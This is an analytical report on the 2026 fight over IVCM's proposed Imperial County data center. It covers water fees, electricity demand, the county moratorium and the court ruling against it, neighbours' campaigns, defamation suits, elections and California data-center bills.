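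IVCM's challenge to the fees is more promising. Farmers pay $20 an acre-foot, existing industrial customers pay $85, and new ones pay up to $1,110 by IVCM's calculation. That total includes a $205 reservation fee, which holds water for up to two years before a project starts. Without it, the charge is about $905, or nearly $800,000 a year for 880 acre-feet, which is small for a $10 billion project. But Proposition 218, a state constitutional amendment, limits such fees to the cost of service, and IID would have to prove that it complied. IVCM says IID never did a cost study. Winning this claim would make the water cheaper but wouldn't give the company a right to it.

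IVCM also accuses IID's directors of bias. Karin Eugenio, the board's chair, wrote an op-ed against the project and posted in April, "I stand against this proposal." However, IID's water manager signed the refusal, and eight days later Eugenio wrongly told a public forum that nobody had asked IID for water. The mistake suggests that the board did not direct the decision.

IID declined to comment on the lawsuit in June. The case was still open in early August, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026), and Bot Mutiny described it as pending on October 12. No later ruling is known.

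### What California knows about data centers' water use

California has no reliable total for data center water use. CalMatters reported in a headline that data centers are guzzling the state's water and "We have no idea how much." After the veto of AB 93, the water-reporting bill, the public still has to rely on developers' forecasts, which are hard to compare because some cover only cooling and others include toilets and landscaping.

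Forecast water use also varies with the cooling design. The forecast for all uses at Saturn Street works out to about 240,000 gallons a year per megawatt. IVCM's figure is about 830,000, three and a half times as much.

IVCM's water forecast is fairly ordinary for a data center of that size. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated in 2024 that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site in 2023 and used 176 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, or roughly a tenth of a gallon per kilowatt-hour. IVCM's data center would use about the same amount per kilowatt-hour at full load.

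The laboratory estimated that generating the data centers' electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons of water, about 12 times the amount they used on site. This average is a poor guide to any one project, because solar panels use almost no water while many gas and geothermal plants need it for cooling. A gas plant with evaporative cooling typically consumes about 200 gallons per megawatt-hour. If such plants supplied all of IVCM's electricity at full load, they would consume about 580 million gallons a year, twice as much as the data center itself. Much of that water might come from outside the valley.

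IVCM could avoid most of its own water use with air-cooled chillers like those planned for Monterey Park. But the chillers would need more electricity, especially on hot afternoons, when IID's grid is under the most strain.

### More electricity than the whole county?

The data center could use almost twice as much electricity as all of Imperial County did in 2024, according to KPBS, which compared state data with the developer's estimates. Running at its full 330 MW all year, it would use about 2,890 gigawatt-hours (330 MW × 8,760 hours). If that is almost double the county's use, the county used somewhat more than 1,445 gigawatt-hours.

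That assumes full load all year, so "almost double" is an upper limit. At 70% of full load, the data center would use about 2,020 gigawatt-hours, at most roughly 1.4 times the county's total. It would use more than the whole county if it averaged somewhat more than half its maximum load, so the basic claim holds up well. The percentage increase for IID would be smaller because the district also serves part of the Coachella Valley.

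Peak demand matters more for reliability because a utility has to meet it on the hottest days. IID's summer peak is somewhat above 1,000 MW, so the data center could add about 30% to it.

IVCM says four IID engineering reports confirm that the site can "readily support" 330 MW. IID replied in December 2025 that technical studies do not amount to approval or a commitment to serve the site, and that it had not confirmed how the project would affect reliability. IID spokesperson Robert Schettler told KPBS that the district's existing infrastructure "would not be sufficient" for such a large increase in demand. According to AI Coachella Valley, an IID feasibility study found that the district might lack capacity unless it imported power.

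Both sides may be partly right. IVCM chose land along a high-voltage transmission line, so connecting the building could be feasible. IID would still have to find enough electricity for it, and said in December that it was looking for a long-term supply for large industrial customers. The valley produces a lot of renewable energy, but much of it is already under contract to other utilities, and solar panels produce nothing at night.

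Residents also fear more outages. Many summer outages are caused by problems with local equipment, such as an overloaded neighborhood transformer. A data center with its own substation would not necessarily make those outages worse. The risk would be greater if IID ran short of power across its system.

The project's 862 megawatt-hours of batteries could halve the data center's demand on the grid for about five hours on a hot evening. But IVCM would have to recharge them later, and they store only about 11% of what the data center would use in a day at full load. They are also its main backup if IVCM installs only 20 generators, and using them to relieve the grid would leave less energy for an outage. No known agreement lets IID draw on the batteries.

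### Who would pay for the upgrades

IID cannot turn down a request for electricity simply because its directors dislike the project. Eugenio said in December 2025 that IID must provide power once a project comes to it, but can do so without harming other customers. That month the board unanimously adopted a resolution requiring developers to pay for any infrastructure their projects need. The resolution also calls for deposits and other charges to discourage speculative applications.

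Kristian Salgado, a resident of Calexico, supported the resolution but wanted enforceable rules, telling the board that guiding principles alone might not protect customers. Schettler had acknowledged that IID did not yet have a plan for charging such a large customer. In June 2026 the board was considering new prices for data centers and other large users, according to KPBS. IVCM claimed in a federal lawsuit against the City of Imperial that IID was delaying its power application and making unreasonable financial demands.

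Large deposits are reasonable for a project of this size. If IVCM paid for a substation and then closed, other customers would owe nothing for its construction. But IID might have signed long-term contracts to buy power for the data center. If it could not resell that power at the same price, its remaining customers would cover the loss. To protect them, IID would need a contract that requires IVCM to keep paying for a minimum amount of electricity, backed by a deposit or a guarantee from a company that could afford to honor it.

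## Imperial County's moratorium, the elections and the bills in the state legislature

IVCM's water dispute with the Imperial Irrigation District (IID) reached the courts in June 2026, according to KVCR News' *Imperial Valley's data center battle offers a glimpse of what could come* (2026). The company also lost the county government's support that month. The Board of Supervisors had approved the company's lot merger 4–1 on April 7, but on June 16 the same five supervisors voted unanimously to stop approving data centers for 45 days. On July 14 they extended the moratorium to a year.

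### The neighbors' campaign

Many neighbors learned of the project from the City of Imperial, which sent flyers and posted about it on Facebook. Fernanda Camarillo, a substitute teacher, found an orange flyer on her doorknob with plans for the empty lot two houses from hers. Francisco Leal, whose back fence marks the edge of the site, read the city's post the day before Thanksgiving 2025 and soon began going door to door. "We just became activists by accident," he told inewsource. The neighbors formed Not In My Back Yard Imperial, and by April they had gathered more than 3,400 signatures against the project.

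Many neighbors objected to the location and the lack of a study more than to data centers in general. Rita Guillen, who has one daughter with asthma and another who is sensitive to noise, said she was not against the development but wanted a formal environmental review. Michelle Hollinger, whose family's company is building homes next to the site, thought a data center could benefit the county if it were built somewhere else. But Chris Scurries, a music teacher and one of the group's most active members, wanted the county to halt data centers altogether.

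Emails that one member obtained through a records request suggest that the county's air pollution control district once considered the project discretionary, which would have required an environmental study under CEQA. In an August 14 email, Sebastian Rucci, IVCM's chief executive, told a district engineer that he disagreed and asked for a meeting. County officials declined to discuss the emails with inewsource because of the lawsuits over the project.

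The project also had local supporters, including the Imperial Valley Economic Development Corporation and Local 1184 of the Laborers' union. "I've seen what happens when work disappears," Mike Dea, the local's business manager, told the supervisors on April 7. Union members and other supporters in orange vests had arrived hours early that day and filled most of the hall, leaving dozens of residents outside in the sun. Residents pointed out that many of the union members lived outside the county. That weakens the claim that the project would reduce local unemployment, although the jobs would still matter to the people who got them.

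In early April, data center opponents also tried to bypass the board by filing the Imperial County Data Center Prohibition Act, an initiative that would have banned data centers on unincorporated land. They hoped to put it on the November ballot. Rucci said it would not affect his project, but IVCM had no building permit and so probably had no vested right to build under the old rules. Opponents of the initiative went to court to stop it from reaching voters.

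At the April 7 meeting, a resident, Jake Tison, announced a recall petition against the board's chair, Peggy Price. Less than a week later, more than 100 people came to a town hall in El Centro, where organizers collected signatures for the initiative and for the recall of two supervisors, KPBS reported. The campaign was sometimes hostile. In March, dozens of residents followed Rucci through a parking lot chanting "Fuera!" ("Get out!"), and Price said she had faced threats.

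### Why the supervisors changed course

A supervisor who disliked the project but felt bound by the zoning code could consistently vote for the merger in April and then, in June, for a pause to rewrite the code. In April the supervisors were applying existing rules, which their planners said allowed data centers as of right. Price wrote a week later that the vote did not "approve, authorize, or commit to any future development," according to inewsource (2026). John Hawk said he had lost sleep over the decision but stressed that IVCM still had to find power and water, KPBS reported.

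On May 19 Jesus Eduardo Escobar and Martha Cardenas-Singh, who had cast the only vote against the merger, asked the board to change its rules so that it could reopen the April decision. Escobar said he had voted yes because he "was following the law," but now wanted to put the data center at that location "to rest." The county's lawyer, Geoffrey Holbrook, warned that the change would conflict with a county ordinance. IVCM later quoted Escobar's remarks in court as evidence that the moratorium targeted a single project.

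On June 2 the board considered guidelines that Price and Cardenas-Singh had proposed for future data centers. After more than two hours of testimony and discussion, it declined to act on them and told staff to return on June 16 with a moratorium and a plan for an advisory committee, according to Beyond Borders News' *Imperial County Supervisors To Consider Data Center Moratorium*. Escobar wanted the moratorium to last six months. The county also held its primary on June 2, and Escobar trailed a challenger, Alvarado, in the early returns, inewsource reported.

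A moratorium needed votes from four of the five supervisors. Price, Escobar and Cardenas-Singh had already moved toward restrictions, so at least one of the other two, Hawk and Ryan Kelley, had to join them. Both had spoken in favor of more technology projects to diversify the county's economy. Kelley's cousin Timothy heads the development corporation that backed IVCM, though Timothy Kelley said he had working relationships with every supervisor.

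Hawk and Kelley both voted yes, which inewsource (2026) called a surprise. They said the county could benefit from more information and a pause. Hawk added that he never wanted people to feel unsafe in their homes. Kelley, who was evidently still open to data centers, paraphrased scripture and compared the committee to a body whose parts have to work together to find "how this could be a possibility."

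Public pressure also mattered. KPBS's *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium* (2026) describes it as the background to the vote, and Rucci said he understood "the pressure they were under." He also warned that the vote "sends a very bad signal" to outsiders because it showed that the rules could change after 18 months of work. Investors might well conclude the same, although the county had never issued IVCM a permit to build.

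### What the moratorium and the committee did

During the moratorium, the county could keep accepting and processing applications at the developers' expense, but it could not issue any permits until the moratorium ended. The moratorium covered both pending and new applications. It also covered a data center's generators, batteries, substations and cooling systems, so a developer could not build those first and wait for permission to add the servers.

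The advisory committee was to recommend zoning and building rules. IVCM said in its court petition that the board gave the committee 18 members, but inewsource reported 19. The members include two supervisors, a representative of each city in the county, and people from labor, business, health care, education, energy and environmental groups. Salata (2026) reported that in July the board chose Hawk and Price for the supervisors' seats and added a seat for IID. News outlets reported that the committee's deadline was January 2027, but IVCM quoted a resolution that asked for recommendations by October 1, 2026, or as soon afterward as practicable.

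The board told the committee to consider how close data centers should be to homes while "avoiding unnecessary restrictions on appropriate industrial development." Those instructions help explain why both supervisors who wanted data centers and those who wanted to stop this one voted for the plan.

### IVCM's lawsuit against the moratorium

IVCM sued the county on June 22. Under an existing agreement, the company was already paying the county's legal costs to defend against the City of Imperial's lawsuit.

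In its petition, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing (IVCM) argued that the county had repeatedly assured it that data centers were allowed as of right. The best evidence is a September 4, 2025 letter in which Jim Minnick, the planning director, called an enclosed data center a permitted use in the light industrial zone. At a workshop in March 2026, a lawyer for the county also said that an application remains subject to the rules in force when it is completed. IVCM said it had relied on the county's written confirmations when it spent more than $5 million on engineering and design.

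These assurances gave IVCM a reasonable complaint about fairness but probably not a right to build. Minnick's letter confirmed the zoning but did not grant a permit, and it warned that the layout crossed parcel lines in ways that did not fully meet the building code. Holbrook told the board on June 16 that, to his knowledge, no pending data center application had vested rights.

The company also pointed out that the county's industrial zones allow about 225 other uses up to a residential property line, including asphalt, cement and fertilizer plants. The county had frozen only data centers, even though IVCM had planned a 191-foot setback. This is a good criticism of the zoning code. A county can regulate one use before others, but it is harder to claim that a data center near homes is an emergency while allowing a fertilizer plant next to homes.

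IVCM argued that the county allowed computer sales, repair and manufacturing in the same zones and had banned only "identical hardware" that processes data. The comparison went too far, because unsold computers do not draw 330 MW or need cooling around the clock.

The petition says that the industrial zoning predates the neighboring homes by 29 years on one part of the site and 12 years on another, which would date the homes to about 2003. Hollinger responds that data centers were not on the list of industrial uses when many people bought their homes. Both are right, since the county added data centers to the list in 2017. Buyers could have expected industry next door, but not necessarily a 950,000-square-foot data center.

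To show what the county stood to lose, IVCM cited an economic analysis that the county had published on April 24. The analysis forecast $2.95 billion in economic output over 30 years, or about $98 million a year. Output is the total value of goods and services produced, so it is much larger than what residents would earn or the county would collect. The more useful figure is the forecast of county tax revenue, which was $481 million over 30 years, or about $16 million a year.

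IVCM's promises do not match the analysis. Brennan reported that the company promised $28.7 million a year in taxes, 2,500 construction jobs and 100 permanent ones. The petition, citing the analysis, gives 1,688 construction jobs and "hundreds" of permanent ones. The company may have counted taxes that go to other agencies, and the analysis may have counted jobs at suppliers. The money had little to do with the lawsuit, because the law on moratoriums depends on whether there is a threat, which a profitable project can still pose.

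Three days before the June vote, IVCM offered to move the data center away from homes and give its 75 acres to the City of Imperial for a park. Rucci had also suggested a compromise site, closer to a fuel storage facility, in a letter to The Desert Review, a local newspaper. IVCM argued that its offer removed the county's concern about homes. The move might have satisfied many neighbors, but it was only an offer, and the moratorium applied to every data center on county land. Moving the data center would also have done little to reduce its demand for water and electricity.

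Some of the petition's other arguments were weak. IVCM cited a 1999 appellate decision that a county may suspend approvals during a moratorium but must keep processing applications. Imperial County's ordinance, however, expressly allowed processing. The company also relied on the Permit Streamlining Act, which sets deadlines for decisions on development applications. That act generally does not cover ministerial projects, and IVCM had insisted all along that its permits were ministerial.

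IVCM also complained that the county had put the moratorium on its agenda at 5 p.m. on a Friday and adopted it less than 72 hours later. But the vote was on Tuesday, more than 72 hours after the posting, and the board had said two weeks earlier that it would take up a moratorium at that meeting.

### Why the court set it aside

IVCM's strongest argument was that the county had not shown the current and immediate threat that state law requires. The county wrote that such a threat existed, but its only explanation was that new permits "may result" in data centers that conflicted with rules it was still considering.

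That reasoning is circular. Any local government rewriting its zoning could say that a new building might conflict with the future rules, so the requirement of an immediate threat would mean nothing. The rest of the ordinance did not identify an immediate threat either. It said the county was "aware of concerns" about data centers near homes and schools, and mentioned "potential harms" without naming any. Huntington Park's freeze on charter schools failed in 2019 for a similar reason.

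In its *Tentative Decision*, the Imperial County Superior Court agreed with IVCM, concluding that Ordinance No. 1616, the June moratorium, lacked the findings that state law requires. According to Dodd, the court found that the county had not provided enough evidence of a current and immediate threat.

The court ruled in August. Imperial County (2026) announced on August 28 that the court had "recently" directed it to set the moratorium aside, and the file name of the tentative decision contains the digits 0821, which suggests August 21. Press reports can make the ruling look later, as Dodd's report is from September 22, at least three and a half weeks after the ruling.

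The county could have made a better case. IID had told it that electrical capacity was limited, and the air district had asked for a health risk assessment of IVCM's generators. But calling the data center an immediate danger would have been awkward while the county was defending, in another case, its decision to exempt the project from environmental review. That case went to trial on July 29.

The July extension did not solve the problem, because state law requires the same findings for an extension. "We will challenge the second one," Rucci said after that vote, according to Salata.

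Winning did not help IVCM much, because the September ruling in the environmental case overturned its lot merger. Other developers had more to gain from the end of the moratorium.

### A new moratorium and the call for a special election

On August 31 the county said its staff were writing a new moratorium that would address the court's objections. Price wanted it to be "thoughtful, legally sound, and responsive" (Imperial County, 2026). On October 6 the board voted to reinstate the moratorium (Suzuki, 2026, *Two Imperial County supervisors press for special election on data centers*). If the board used the usual 45-day period, it had until November 20 to extend it.

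The new moratorium could face a second legal challenge, because state law allows another moratorium only in response to different circumstances. The county's best defense is probably the environmental ruling, which found evidence that the project could cause harm and left the county to carry out a review. But that evidence concerns one project and shows only possible harm, while the moratorium law requires an immediate threat.

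At the October meeting the board also discussed a measure that would require voters to approve large data centers. Escobar and Cardenas-Singh wanted a special election on data centers. Dozens of residents came, and most of those who spoke supported giving voters the final say, but some supervisors opposed it, according to *Imperial County explores ballot measure to shift data center approvals* (Niebla, 2026). Niebla wrote that the board took no votes at the meeting, but it did vote on the moratorium, though not on the ballot proposal.

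The measure would be harder to write than a ban like Monterey Park's. California voters can decide legislative questions such as zoning, but generally not whether to issue a particular permit. The county would probably have to require a zoning or general plan change for each data center and send that change to the voters. Developers would then have to pay for a project's design and an environmental study before voters decided whether to allow it.

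The call for a special election also suggests that the residents' own initiative had not reached the November ballot. If it had, voters would have decided on a full ban a month later.

### The defamation suits

Rucci and IVCM also sued some of their critics. Rucci sued KPBS over a January report on the project, alleging "character assassination." In the spring he sued an Imperial County resident, the environmental group Comite Civico del Valle and its executive director, Luis Olmedo, for defamation. The resident disputed the claims, and the group called the case against it meritless.

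On July 16, the Imperial County Superior Court granted a special motion that ended the case against the group and Olmedo (Fong, 2026, *Imperial County Superior Court dismisses data center lawsuit*). California created this kind of motion to protect people from lawsuits over what they say on public issues. Once the defendant shows that a lawsuit targets such speech, the plaintiff must produce admissible evidence that the case has at least some merit. The court found that Rucci and IVCM had produced none (Fong, 2026).

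The court dismissed the suit early and did not have to decide whether everything the group had said was true. A defendant who wins this kind of dismissal can usually recover legal fees from the plaintiff, which makes it riskier for a developer to sue its opponents.

### The valley's cities and the other projects

Several of the valley's cities acted on their own. Calipatria's council was the first in the county to take up a moratorium, and in May it voted unanimously to draft one that would last five years, KXO Radio reported. The city's mayor said the only place data centers exist "is in hell," according to inewsource (2026). State law limits urgency moratoriums to two years, so Calipatria would need to use the ordinary zoning procedure for a five-year halt.

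Brawley's council rejected a temporary moratorium in May, but the City of Imperial adopted a 45-day one in early June. KXO Radio reported that Imperial's staff wanted time to learn how data centers work and what they need. That is a sensible reason to pause, but on its own it would not satisfy the requirement that defeated the county's moratorium. The issue had practical importance for the city because IVCM said it controlled 95 acres inside the city, next to its county site.

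*After months of public outcry, Imperial Valley cities are hitting the brakes* (Suzuki, 2026) described a growing patchwork of moratoriums and possible bans in the valley by August, while plans for more data centers were coming to light. On September 17, Calexico's council voted for a ban, according to Meyers. Uneven restrictions can push developers from one place to another, as had already happened when IVCM left the City of Imperial for county land just outside it.

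Developers had proposed more than $15 billion of data centers in Imperial County by June, according to QOSHE's *California county halts data center boom after huge backlash* (2026). IVCM's project accounts for about $10 billion of that. Some of the other developers also wanted to build on industrial land and claimed to be exempt from state environmental review, inewsource reported. IVCM told the court that its application was the only one in the county, while the county's ordinance referred to "applications." The other developers may not have formally applied.

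Rucci was also discussing a smaller data center with the Fort Yuma Quechan Indian Tribe, whose reservation lies along the Colorado River. Jonathan Koteen, the tribe's president, confirmed the preliminary talks and said the jobs and revenue had to be balanced against care for the tribe's land, water and culture. Some members were already trying to recall Koteen over a lack of openness in the tribal government. A county moratorium would generally not apply on tribal land, so the tribe would have to decide for itself whether to allow the data center.

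### The data center as an election issue

The election most directly connected to the project was the race for IID's board, which controls the water and electricity IVCM needs. Carlos Duran challenged the incumbent, Alex Cardenas, for the District 1 seat on June 2. Duran had promoted the data center on a Facebook page and described himself as a "community information representative" of IVCM. His financial disclosure listed between $10,000 and $100,000 in income from the company for media work, and IVCM also gave his campaign $10,000, inewsource reported.

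Rucci replied that the company had disclosed all its contributions and that the First Amendment protects supporting a candidate. Both points are correct, but voters had good reason to care about the payments. Duran promised to stay out of any decision on the project if elected. State conflict-of-interest law would probably have required the same for at least a year after the last payment, so the promise added little during that time.

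The data center dispute affected both the supervisors' chances of staying in office and their decisions. Escobar's push to reopen the merger came two weeks before the primary, and the recall campaigns began while the board still supported the project. This doesn't prove that supervisors acted out of fear for their seats, because Cardenas-Singh had opposed the merger from the start and the evidence about power and pollution had grown since 2025. By the end of October, residents of both parties were taking their anger over the data center into local races, Meyers reported. One was Diana Salcedo, a retired probation officer who had moved to a smaller home in the City of Imperial before she learned of the plans.

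### The bills in Sacramento

Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator whose district includes the Imperial and Coachella Valleys, got involved before most of the public hearings. In December 2025 he wrote to ask the supervisors why the county had exempted the first stages of IVCM's project from environmental review. He also planned to introduce statewide standards for data centers, according to his office's *Senator Padilla Calls for Public Input and Review*.

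The press release says that data centers can raise other customers' bills and that their share of US electricity, 4.4% in 2023, would triple in three years. It cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, but the laboratory forecast a share of about 6.7% to 12% by 2028, and only the top of that range is close to triple the 2023 share.

In 2026 Padilla introduced a bill that would make data centers subject to CEQA and give developers a faster process if they met certain environmental and safety standards. Developers would no longer be able to avoid a study by arguing that local zoning made their permits ministerial, which was the central dispute in Imperial County. In return, Padilla said, they would get "much lower risk of protracted litigation and timelines." That could have helped IVCM, which tried to save time by avoiding a study and lost more than a year. The bill's value to neighbors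 would depend on how strict the standards were, since a faster process leaves less time to find mistakes in a study.

Another of Padilla's bills would make data centers pay special electricity rates so that households would not bear the cost of serving them. His earlier law, SB 57, authorizes the California Public Utilities Commission to study by 2027 whether data centers shift costs to other customers. The commission regulates the rates of private utilities such as Southern California Edison, but IID's elected board sets its own, so special rates that only the commission could enforce would protect households in Monterey Park but not those in the Imperial Valley.

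Padilla also proposed changing who sits on the county's air pollution control district so that it would watch polluting projects more closely, according to Piedmont Exedra. The emails about whether IVCM's project was discretionary show that this matters, because an air district that treats a large set of generators as discretionary can trigger an environmental study even if the county's planners think none is needed.

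Monterey Park residents' complaints were closer to the subject of SB 978, Senator Sasha Renée Pérez's bill on diesel generators and electricity costs. Councilmember Henry Lo had backed the bill in February. Rules limited to diesel would not affect IVCM's generators, which would burn natural gas.
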